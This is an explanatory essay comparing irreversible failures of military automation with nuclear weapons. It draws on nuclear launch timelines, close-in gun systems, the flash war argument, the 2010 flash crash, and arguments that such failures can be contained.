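# Irreversible failures of military automation, compared with nuclear weapons

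## What it means for a military mistake to be irreversible

Military automation is the use of machines for work that people in armed forces used to do, such as watching for attackers, sorting targets, aiming, and in some cases choosing when to fire. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists air-defence guns, robotic sentries and several other classes of weapon that can find and attack targets by themselves once someone has deployed them. Some of these weapons have been in service for decades.

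A military mistake is irreversible when nobody has the time or means to correct it. Machine failures are usually reversible, because someone notices the problem, switches the machine off and repairs it. Some critics of military automation argue that certain automated decisions resemble the use of nuclear weapons, because a single error may be irreversible, and that such decisions are becoming more common. Others answer that engineers and commanders can contain nearly all of these failures. Some strategists also see a use for a response that nobody can call off, since an enemy who knows about it has more reason not to attack.

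An irreversible failure is a mistake whose main consequences nobody can prevent or undo by the time someone recognises it. The point of commitment is the moment after which the people who started an action can no longer stop it. The correction window, a descriptive phrase rather than an established term, is the time between the start of a mistaken action and the point of commitment. Recall means ordering a force or weapon already on its way to turn back or stand down.

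### One decision, from radar to reply

In early 2024, the Houthi militia in Yemen was firing ballistic missiles at ships in the Red Sea. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a transcript of a CBS television report, gives timings from a destroyer captain who was there. The ship's sensors detect a missile one to two minutes before it would arrive. The crew works out what the object is and where it is heading, and the captain then has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. If the captain orders a shot, the crew launches an interceptor, which hits the missile, misses, or hits something else. The owner of whatever it hit then decides how to respond.

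Suppose the radar track was really a friendly aircraft. During sensing and assessment, stopping is easy because the ship won't fire until the captain gives the order. Between the order and the launch, somebody has to shout "hold" fast enough. After the launch, the crew can prevent the hit only if they can still steer the interceptor away or disable it. After the hit, the captain can only limit what follows, by ceasing fire and by telling the other side quickly and believably what happened. If the other side has already fired back, the captain can't end the exchange alone, because both sides have to stop.

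### Three kinds of irreversibility

A military mistake that kills people harms its victims permanently. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, with human operators involved in the decisions. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, warns against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence, and cites the February 28, 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

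A rifle bullet can also do permanent harm, as can a bomb that a pilot drops by eye on the wrong house. If permanent harm were the test, every lethal error in war would count as nuclear-like, and we would learn nothing about automation from the comparison. The Patriot shootdowns did permanent harm, but afterward commanders could still investigate, change the rules, and order the batteries to hold fire.

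A mistake can also become irreversible through loss of control, when a weapon's owner can no longer recall or redirect it, whatever they have learned since releasing it. Escalation makes a mistake irreversible in another way. Once an opponent has acted on the mistake, it is only one of the reasons for the fighting, even if the side that made it admits it at once. The comparison with nuclear weapons depends mainly on loss of control and escalation, because they determine whether the harm spreads beyond the first victims.

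### What closes off correction

Five features of a weapon or a situation remove the chance to correct a mistake. The most obvious is that nobody can recall the weapon. Knight-Boyle (2025) notes in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of American launch authority, that nobody can disarm or recall land-based or submarine-based nuclear missiles after firing. A buried mine is a far smaller weapon with the same property.

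A mistake can also be irreversible because a weapon acts faster than people can react, even if it has an off switch. Warships carry close-in weapon systems, which are radar-guided guns or short-range missiles that destroy incoming missiles in the last moments before impact. Because the threat may be seconds away, the U.S. Navy built them to respond automatically and faster than any person could, as Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems*. A sailor can switch such a gun off, but not in time to save a target it has just misidentified as a missile.

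To the opponent, the mistake looks like an attack. A retraction has to persuade someone who has good reason to suspect a trick and may also be facing a deadline. Poor information makes that harder. Knight-Boyle points out that when a type of missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, warning sensors cannot detect which one it is carrying. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, says that after the first nuclear use "all bets are off", and he expects leaders to delegate later decisions, some of them probably to AI.

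A failure across many systems at once removes the backups normally used to correct errors. The United States guards against this in missile warning by comparing data from infrared satellites and ground radars, which work on different physical principles, so one fault is unlikely to affect both. Shared software could weaken that protection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, warns that an error from a flawed or tampered model could spread through connected systems, and that a small fault at one point could have outsized effects elsewhere. The article found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch decisions.

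Last, the damage may be so large that nobody can apply the lesson. Knight-Boyle describes the American launch system as the product of decades of trial and error, in which planners added and dropped procedures as they found weaknesses. A large nuclear exchange might leave no survivors with a functioning government to make such corrections, and no later occasion to use them.

### The nuclear baseline

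A long-range missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half that. For the missiles in American silos to leave before the attacking missiles land, a warning has to reach the president and an order has to reach the crews within that time. Planners call the sensors, networks and procedures that carry these messages nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

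Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, reconstructed the sequence for a Russian attack. The table lists Blair's times and what could still prevent an American launch at each one. In a false alarm, the sequence starts with a false signal instead of a real missile.

| Time after Russian launch | What happens | What could still stop the American response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines | Warning crews judge the signal false |
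| 4 minutes | Warning teams report how confident they are | With no confidence in the threat, nobody alerts the president |
| 4–10 minutes | The president joins an emergency conference and hears the options | Advisers raise doubts |
| 10–15 minutes | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight | The radars find nothing |
| 10–17 minutes | The president deliberates | The president chooses to wait |
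| 17–20 minutes | The president gives the order; the Pentagon verifies the president's identity and transmits | A cancelling order, if it arrives first |
| 20–22 minutes | Crews check the codes and unlock the missiles | A cancelling order, if it arrives first |
| 22–27 minutes | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Nothing, for those already fired |
| 27–30 minutes | Russian warheads begin to land | Nothing, for those already fired |
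| 35–40 minutes | Submarines begin to fire | Before that, a cancelling order, if communications survive |
| 50–60 minutes | American missile warheads strike Russia | Nothing |
| 8–12 hours | Bombers release their weapons | Recall, until they do |

Several estimates give the president only minutes to deliberate. Blair's schedule allows seven, and the Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten. Blair's earlier article, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), gives six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, after a briefing that may last only 30 seconds. NTI, a nonprofit group that works on nuclear risk, estimates two or three minutes at best. These figures are reconstructions, and they depend on how much of the half-hour is spent working out whether the attack is real.

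The time pressure comes from a policy option called launch on warning, which means launching nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. An attacker knows where the fixed silos are, so a president who waits may lose the missiles in them and perhaps the means of giving orders. American officials often use the term launch under attack for much the same thing. Gebara (2024), in Air Force testimony to Congress, said China meant to adopt a launch-on-warning stance as it filled out three new fields with at least 300 silos.

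Defenders of prompt launch fairly point out that nobody forces a president to use it. The Institute for Defense Analyses notes that a president can always wait for more information, though waiting could sometimes leave the country worse off. The Congressional Research Service also reports the argument that a president is unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Blair replied that the procedure itself pushes towards launch, because crews and commanders work through checklists expecting the president to say yes. Submarines complicate the case for haste, since they can wait for months before launching.

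The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Importance of the Nuclear Triad* (2020) responds to the charge that its missiles are on a "hair trigger" by stressing that crews cannot fire without a valid presidential order and the code that comes with it. That is a good answer to worries about a rogue officer or a short circuit, but it doesn't address the possibility that a president gives a valid order because of a false warning.

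Launching a bomber is mostly reversible because its crew can receive a recall order by radio and turn the aircraft round. By Blair's 2018 figures, the flight from its American base to the edge of the target country takes about eight hours. Commanders can therefore send bombers up early in a crisis and bring them home if it passes. By contrast, a ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes, and its warheads then coast to their targets. Deployed nuclear missiles also lack the destruct devices that officials use to blow up test missiles in flight.

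### When a mistake is correctable

All this reduces to a simple condition. Someone can correct a mistake only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit a stop order < correction window.

Noticing means having good enough grounds to think the action is wrong, which may take far longer than seeing that it is under way. Transmission includes any checks the receiving crew must make to confirm that the stop order is genuine. A single slow step can use up the whole window, and if the window is zero, improving the other three terms does not help.

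On Blair's 2019 schedule, the bombers get their order about 20 minutes into the crisis and release their first weapons at eight hours, which leaves roughly seven hours and forty minutes to call them back. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that headquarters takes an hour to discover that the warning was false, half an hour to argue about it, and ten minutes to reach the crews. If the radios still work, the crews would hear of the recall an hour and forty minutes after the order, with six hours to spare.

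There is very little time to cancel the launch of a land-based missile. The president finishes giving the order at about 17½ minutes, and the first missiles fire at 22, four and a half minutes later. The launch order takes up to two minutes to format and transmit, and the crews need up to two more to check it and carry it out. If a stop order takes as long, half a minute remains to notice the error and decide to cancel. Knight-Boyle's figures leave even less time, with missiles able to fire as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order. Blair's 2018 article also concludes, without giving a calculation, that Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, could scramble to issue a termination order, but that it would almost certainly come too late.

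The window for catching a false alarm is about 22 minutes when measured from the false signal instead of the president's order. The best chance of catching the error comes early in that window, when a sceptical officer can still decline to pass the alarm on, as a Soviet officer did in 1983. A president who orders a launch before the ground radars report loses one of the main ways to detect the error.

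Nuclear missiles cannot be recalled after launch. The warheads take about half an hour to arrive, but even if the people who fired them knew for certain by then that the warning was false, all wanted to stop the strike, and had perfect communications, they could not stop it.

A close-in gun leaves even less time to prevent a mistake than a missile still in its silo. Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS*, an enthusiasts' reference page, gives a reported time of 5.5 seconds from automatic detection to kill for the Dutch-designed Goalkeeper gun against a missile at twice the speed of sound. Based on figures from NavWeaps, another reference site, the shells take a little under two seconds to cover 2,000 metres, so a person would have around four seconds to notice, decide and press a button to prevent the shot. The burst lasts about 0.2 seconds. The American Phalanx allows no more time. Defense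 Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts its range at a couple of miles and the speed of the missiles it faces at half a mile to a mile per second, so a missile is within range for two to four seconds.

A mistaken burst from a Goalkeeper gun would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. The gun's effective range is about two kilometres, and the burst would most likely hit one aircraft or one ship. Irreversibility concerns whether people can correct a mistake. How much the mistake matters is a separate question, which depends on the weapon's reach and on what an opponent does next. With a gun like this, someone also makes the real decision earlier, when choosing to switch on the automatic mode with friendly aircraft nearby.

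### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

That earlier choice is one reason the usual terms for human control can mislead. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) sorts machines by the role a person plays in their operation. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person to approve the action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

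With a person in the loop, a weapon does not fire if that person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time. With a person on the loop, it fires unless the supervisor intervenes, so the supervisor has to stop every mistaken shot in time. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised automatic defences against attacks too fast for people to respond to. A supervisor who has four seconds to intervene is on the loop by definition, but has little more control over that shot than someone out of the loop.

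Even a simple weapon such as a mine can operate without a human in the loop once someone has armed it, so these labels don't indicate how sophisticated a machine is. Each label applies to a function rather than a whole weapon, because a person may control one function and software another. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system only analyses data or recommends an action, and a person formally decides. Agahi considers today's American missile-warning systems close to decision support, because semi-automated tools detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret them. Messmer worries that such operators may have too little time or information to challenge the machine's output, in which case their approval adds little.

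Putting people at every step does not guarantee that a mistake can be stopped, either. Each squadron of 50 American land-based missiles has five two-officer launch crews, which turn keys to "vote" for a launch. Only two votes are needed, so, as Knight-Boyle notes, the missiles would still launch if three crews refused.

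## The case that some automated decisions allow no second chance

The argument began with nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara was the American Secretary of Defense in October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. In Errol Morris's 2003 documentary *The Fog of War*, McNamara says that any honest commander will admit to having killed people by mistake, perhaps even a hundred thousand. Commanders normally learn from such mistakes, if slowly. But he says there would be "no learning period with nuclear weapons", because one mistake would destroy nations.

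McNamara also describes an intelligence error that he discovered only thirty years later. During the crisis, the CIA said that the warheads for the missiles had not yet reached Cuba, and American planners prepared for 1,080 air sorties against the island on the first day of an attack. At a meeting in Havana in January 1992, McNamara learned that 162 nuclear warheads had been there at the height of the crisis. Fidel Castro said he had urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to use them if the Americans attacked. If the air attack had gone ahead, Washington would probably have found out about the error only after the bombing began.

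The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader version of the claim in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. People learned to manage car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, because these happened many times and left survivors. Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, since there is no chance to learn from the error, so people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

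Both men base their case on the size of the disaster, so it is hard to apply to most weapons. Bostrom says that a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, would not be an existential risk, however terrible for the cities it hit. By that standard, hardly any failure of an automated weapon would qualify by itself. To extend the claim to military automation, one has to show that a small failure could grow into a very large one, or that people lose the second chance for some other reason.

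### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, tries to show both. In Carnegie Council's *Army of None*, a 2018 talk about his book of that name, he starts with the stock market. Trading programs act in milliseconds and sometimes interact in unexpected ways. Firms keep their algorithms secret from competitors, so nobody can find these interactions in advance by testing the programs together. Regulators deal with this by installing circuit breakers, preset rules that halt automated activity when it passes a threshold so that people can review it.

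Scharre worries about a flash war, in which opposing automated systems start or escalate fighting faster than people can intervene, and he says war has no referee to call a time-out. He made the same comparison in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and again in an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, where he asked how anyone would end a war happening at superhuman speed.

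Scharre doesn't present the argument as a list, but it can be set out as seven premises:

1. Complex automated systems sometimes fail in ways that testing did not reveal.
2. Opposing systems can interact to produce harm that neither side intended, even when each works as designed.
3. These interactions can be too fast for people to notice the problem, decide what to do and send a stop order.
4. No common authority can halt both sides at once.
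5. In some cases the harm would be very large, and nobody could undo it.
6. Military competition pushes states to adopt such systems anyway.
7. When nobody could correct a mistake, people should prevent it in advance instead of relying on learning from it.

Every premise except the last is empirical, so evidence could show it to be false. The last is Bostrom's judgment about how to treat risk, and someone could accept the other premises and still reject it, for example because prevention costs too much. Each empirical premise also needs its own support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about AI catastrophes in general: evidence that a system can fail does not show that the failure will spread or that attempts to stop it will fail.

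### How well the premises stand up

The claim about testing has good support. Scharre describes how the first F-22 fighters to fly across the International Date Line lost most of their computer systems when the date changed. The pilots got home by following a tanker aircraft that did not have those systems. The engineers of one of the world's most advanced aircraft had missed a fault that any flight across the Pacific would expose.

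Warning systems are harder still to test. Engineers can try a self-driving car on real roads, but nobody has examples of a surprise nuclear attack to train or test a program on. Scharre also describes VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s that estimated the likelihood of an American surprise attack from indicators such as blood-bank stocks. The KGB rewarded its agents for sending reports, so they sent bogus ones, a problem that better software would not have fixed.

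Two programs that each work as intended can together produce an absurd result. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, a 2015 essay, describes a harmless case in which the price of a textbook on fly genetics rose above $23.6 million on Amazon. One bookseller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the second program set its price at 0.9983 times the first's, so each full round multiplied the price by about 1.268. At that rate, a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after about 52 rounds. Each rule looks sensible if the competitor's price is fixed, and neither bookseller could have found the problem by testing its own program alone.

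Whether weapons could interact too fast for people to intervene depends on where they are fighting. Scharre told the Carnegie audience that a flash war between physical machines was "probably not that plausible", because ships and vehicles take time to move and people could begin to react. He is much more worried about cyberspace, where programs can act on each other within milliseconds. In 2025 he still expected the wider shift towards fighting at machine speed to take decades. These concessions mean that his argument applies best to cyber operations and defences against very fast missiles, and only weakly to most battlefield robots.

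Scharre thinks competition will make the problem grow. He cites Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race to build advanced AI would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and could lead states to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. They acknowledge that several governments have given assurances against this, but doubt that every nuclear power, especially a weaker state that was losing ground, would keep to them.

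Some evidence from business suggests that institutions will adopt a system they can't explain once it performs well. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) describes how the hedge fund company Man Group first quarantined a trading program because its engineers could not say why it made its trades. The company rapidly expanded its use of the program after test runs made steady profits, though no one had found a way to explain all its trades.

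Price and colleagues, all serving American officers when they wrote, also described a fictional flash war in which no machine fires without permission. A Chinese vessel carrying secret weapons sinks after a collision at 4:35 in the morning. China's AI adviser is connected to logistics and other non-lethal systems, which begin preparing for trouble. The American AI adviser detects the preparations and recommends a show of force, which American leaders approve at 5:15. The Chinese adviser treats this as the start of an attack and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders agree at 5:20. Seven seconds later the American system warns that missiles will land in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike, and by 6:24 millions of people are dead.

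This scenario is fictional, so it can't show that such a war is likely, but it illustrates how the feedback could work even with a human in the loop on both sides. Each approval gave the other side's machine new evidence of hostile intent. No flash war has ever happened, so support for the claim that automation could cause very large, irreversible harm comes from scenarios like this one, from war games (including some played by language models), and from comparison with markets.

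### The 2010 flash crash

On May 6, 2010, American markets were already down because of the debt crisis in Greece. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had fallen about 2.5%, and buyers were becoming scarce. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by their staffs (CFTC and SEC, 2010), reconstructs what followed.

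At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

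Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program, which set its pace by volume, sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

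At 2:45:13 the high-frequency firms began passing the same contracts back and forth. Over the next 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, and the price dropped a further 1.7%. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers came back. The price steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

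The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro (2010), told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow lost 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m., which took it more than 9% below the previous day's close. It regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. Meanwhile, many trading firms' programs had reached preset limits and paused. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, the data was faulty, or some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. With no real buyers left for some shares, sell orders went through at placeholder prices as low as a penny, while a few purchases went through at $100,000 a share.

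By 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and the Dow ended the day down 3.2%. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made since 2:40 at a price at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 price. They canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. A sale at half the earlier price still stood, and the investor who made it bore the loss.

Explaining the crash took much longer than reversing it. The CFTC and SEC staffs published their findings nearly five months later and gave the fund's sale a central role. In 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London who had placed bogus orders to mislead other traders. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that his trades may have contributed to what it calls a $1 trillion sell-off. Prices could recover without anyone settling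 who was to blame, but a government that believes it is under attack may have to decide who is responsible within minutes.

Regulators also changed the rules. The fall on May 6 was too small to trip the existing market-wide circuit breaker in the United States. According to *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*, a note by the law firm Cooley, the breaker had tripped only once since 1988. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for single stocks. A single mistaken trade could trip these, so in May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that blocks trades in a stock after a large, sudden price move, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. It revised the market-wide breaker at the same time. White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility* describes a new 15-minute halt, meant to give people enough time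 to judge the decline with less disruption than the older, longer halts.

### Remedies that a war lacks

| What helped after the crash | What made it possible | Nearest thing in war |
|---|---|---|
| A five-second halt in futures trading | The exchange could stop every buyer and seller at once | Each side can halt its own weapons, but not the enemy's |
| Cancelled trades | The exchanges had records of each trade and the power to void it | None for deaths; a government can apologise and pay compensation |
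| A public investigation | Regulators could collect records from all the firms | Each side studies its own systems and hides them from the other |
| New circuit breakers | A regulator could approve rules for every exchange | Rules a state sets for itself, or an agreement with its rivals |

Cancelling the trades has no wartime counterpart. The other three remedies have partial counterparts, but they depend on an opponent's cooperation, which is likely to be scarcest when the two sides are shooting at each other.

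The crash also suggests that a one-sided halt can make things worse. The five-second stop helped because it applied to everyone trading E-Minis. When individual firms paused their programs a few moments later, they removed buyers from a market that others were still selling into, and some prices collapsed. Schapiro described a dispute about whether the New York Stock Exchange had helped by slowing trading in stocks that were falling sharply. Some people thought this had only sent orders to other exchanges that were still trading automatically, while others thought it had attracted buyers.

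Defense One describes the military version, in which two countries have cyber defences that automatically trace an intrusion and attack its source. A small theft of data sets off a counterattack, which sets off another, and the exchange spreads to new networks. Officials in one country notice and want to stop, but if they switch off their own counterattacks first, the other side's program may continue to damage their networks. Both governments therefore have a reason to carry on even though both would prefer to stop. They would need a way to stop together and to trust that the other had done so, which an off switch on each side would not provide.

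### Why high accuracy may not be enough

Even if engineers can make the machines very accurate, that may not be enough. Two short calculations, using only illustrative inputs, show why.

Let p be the chance that any one decision produces a serious error that nobody corrects in time, and let n be the number of decisions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

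Suppose a system makes a serious error once in every 10,000 decisions, and nobody can ever catch the error in time. The chance of at least one uncorrected error is about 9.5% over 1,000 decisions and about 63% over 10,000. If people had enough time to catch 99 out of every 100 errors, the chance of an uncorrected error would fall to one in a million per decision, or about 1% over 10,000 decisions. Making the system itself 100 times more reliable would reduce the risk by the same amount.

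McNamara made the same argument without the formula. In a 2003 list of lessons that the Choices Program reproduces, he wrote that the "indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons" would lead to the destruction of nations. If the chance of disaster were 1% each year, the chance over 50 years would be about 39%, and it would keep rising towards certainty.

That conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying roughly constant. People can learn from near misses even if they can't learn from the disaster itself, and American launch procedures changed this way over decades. If the risk began at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which may be wrong. If a thousand weapons share one flaw, they may go for long periods without an error and then all fail together, which could be much harder to contain.

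The other calculation concerns alarms. Suppose that a real attack happens on one day in 100,000, and that a warning system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days. A million days would bring about 10 real attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore about 10 in 1,010, or 1%, even though the system is correct 99.9% of the time.

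A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. If it had the same false-alarm rate, both sensors would give false alarms together on about one in a million days without an attack, and a joint alarm would be real about 91% of the time. American missile warning relies on this when it checks satellite warnings against ground radar, but the president has to wait for the radar reports. A shared fault, or a decision made before the second report arrives, removes most of the benefit.

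The chance that an alarm is real also changes in a crisis. If officials have good reason to put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100, an alarm from a single sensor is about 91% likely to be real, so the 1% figure doesn't justify ignoring every alarm. But a crisis may also produce more false alarms, because both sides move forces and run exercises, and officials can't look up the true chance of an attack. Engineers can measure how often a system gives false alarms in peacetime because they have many quiet days to study, but they have no such record for surprise attacks. Scharre therefore objects to trusting a machine's estimate that a surprise attack is 70% likely.

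### What it is worth to wait

There may be a reason to hold back even when an alarm is probably real. Two economics papers from 1974 explain why: Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both analyze how to choose when one option is permanent and better information is coming.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or wait for a survey. There is an even chance that the dam will be worth 10 more than the untouched valley, or 6 less. Building now gains 2 on average. Waiting gains 5 on average, because the government will build only if the survey favours the dam, which gives it an even chance of gaining 10 or nothing. Building now therefore loses the difference of 3, which economists call quasi-option value. This holds even if the government is indifferent to risk. Henry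 showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the permanent option too often.

Firing a weapon that nobody can recall is irreversible, like building a dam, whereas a commander who holds fire can still shoot later. Other things being equal, a military should therefore accept some disadvantage to keep the decision open. A machine that picks the action with the best average result on present information ignores the value of being able to decide later, so it will fire too readily.

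The main difficulty is that in war other things are seldom equal, because waiting can be irreversible too. The valley will still be there next year, but a ship that waits to identify an incoming missile may be on fire before the answer arrives. Let q be the chance that the threat is real, r the chance that waiting would let a real threat get through, H the harm if it does, and F the harm of firing at something innocent. If waiting reveals the truth and firing at once always works, then waiting is better when

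q × r × H < (1 − q) × F.

Suppose the approaching object is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly aircraft, and that a hit on the ship would be three times as bad as shooting down the aircraft. Waiting is then better only if it would let through fewer than one missile in three. The captain has even less reason to wait if the extra seconds might not be enough to identify the object.

For a close-in gun, r is nearly 1, and the case for automatic fire is strong. r is much lower for a president whose missiles are on submarines at sea than for one who depends on silos. Long before any crisis, therefore, governments influence the value of waiting through the forces they buy and where they put them. They also influence it for their rivals, because a faster weapon on one side gives the other side less time to wait safely and a stronger reason to automate its reply.

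## The case that most automated failures can be contained

Whether a malfunction becomes a catastrophe depends on several human choices. Someone has to connect the machine to a major weapon, and an opposing government has to treat the malfunction as an attack. Sceptics of the nuclear comparison think people will usually make these choices well because they have strong selfish reasons to.

### Who would hand over the launch decision

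Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay for AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear use. Singer's technical reasons are that an opponent could try to fool the machine with false data, that defences against this have proved hard to build, and that training data is scarce, as it is for warning systems. Singer also cites the American defence authorisation act for 2025, which calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, but grants that laws can change and leaders can ignore them.

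The political reasons are stronger. Whether to use nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and people who reach the top of government seldom doubt their own judgment. Elected leaders would also face a public that distrusts AI. According to Singer, only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from it even "almost all of the time". An autocrat who has spent years gathering power has little reason to give the largest part of it to software. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to order a launch.

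Militaries also have little need for AI help with nuclear targeting. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and AI helped them track what was moving where. Nuclear targets, by contrast, are mostly large, and planners chose most of them long ago. Singer adds that in a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none concerned nuclear decisions. This is fairly weak evidence, since a military is unlikely to publish requests for its most secret work.

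In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Stanford security researcher Lin (2025) agrees that nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer the launch decision. But Lin also describes how a leader could keep the decision and still lose control of it. Software reads the satellites and radars, weighs the results, and sends the leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader still decides, but knows only what the software has supplied. Singer says leaders won't follow a machine's advice against their own judgment, but a leader in this position would have nothing to base a contrary judgment on.

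Militaries are already moving partly in this direction. In a foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners, Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that policy still keeps AI out of launch decisions, even as it enters sensing, warning and decision support. AI could also influence leaders without recommending anything. In a 2018 article on the World Economic Forum's website, a nuclear specialist at the RAND Corporation warns that people who expect to lose if they hesitate may have "itchier trigger fingers". RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* predicts that AI's main nuclear effect will be on how people think about escalation.

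Singer accepts much of this and warns in the same essay that AI-guided hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could reduce the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to under 10. The argument is therefore a reason not to fear that a machine will launch missiles by itself, but a person could still launch them because of a machine's mistake.

The claim about autocrats also needs a qualification. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that a ruler who distrusts soldiers may want fewer people between the order and the launch, because any of them might refuse. Automating those jobs would preserve the ruler's authority but remove officers who might have caught an error.

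### From malfunction to war

Even if a machine fails and kills people across a border, a government still has to choose to go to war. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960), an essay prompted partly by novels about nuclear war, argues that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident may prompt that choice, but the government's opponent can try to influence it.

This view has some historical support. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, cites modern research tracing the First World War to deliberate choices, although it is the usual example for the many theories of conflict that assume a crisis can slide into a war nobody chose. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) calls truly inadvertent wars rare and lists provocations that did not lead to war, including an Iranian-backed drone strike that killed three American soldiers in January 2024. If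 leaders can hold back after a deliberate attack, they can presumably hold back after an accident. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) think a military mishap might serve as a pretext for war but not as its cause.

The best reply comes from Schelling's own essay. A frightened government compares the war it could start now with the worse war it might suffer if it waits. Let p be the chance that the enemy is about to attack, S the loss in a war the government starts, and W the loss in a war the enemy starts. If waiting costs nothing when no attack is coming, then striking first gives the smaller expected loss when

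p × W > S, or p > S/W.

If striking first would reduce the loss only from 100 to 95, the government would need to be more than 95% sure of an attack. If it would reduce the loss to 40, the government would need to be only more than 40% sure, and could rationally start a war that it thought was probably unnecessary. The government would still be deciding to strike, but an accident that raised its estimate of the chance of an attack from 5% to 50% would be most of the reason. Each side also knows that the other feels the same urgency, which raises its estimate further.

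Schelling's remedy was to build forces that do not have to act immediately. Even if bombers on patrol have more accidents than bombers on runways, they can lower the risk of accidental war, because some would survive a surprise attack and their commanders can therefore take longer to check an alarm.

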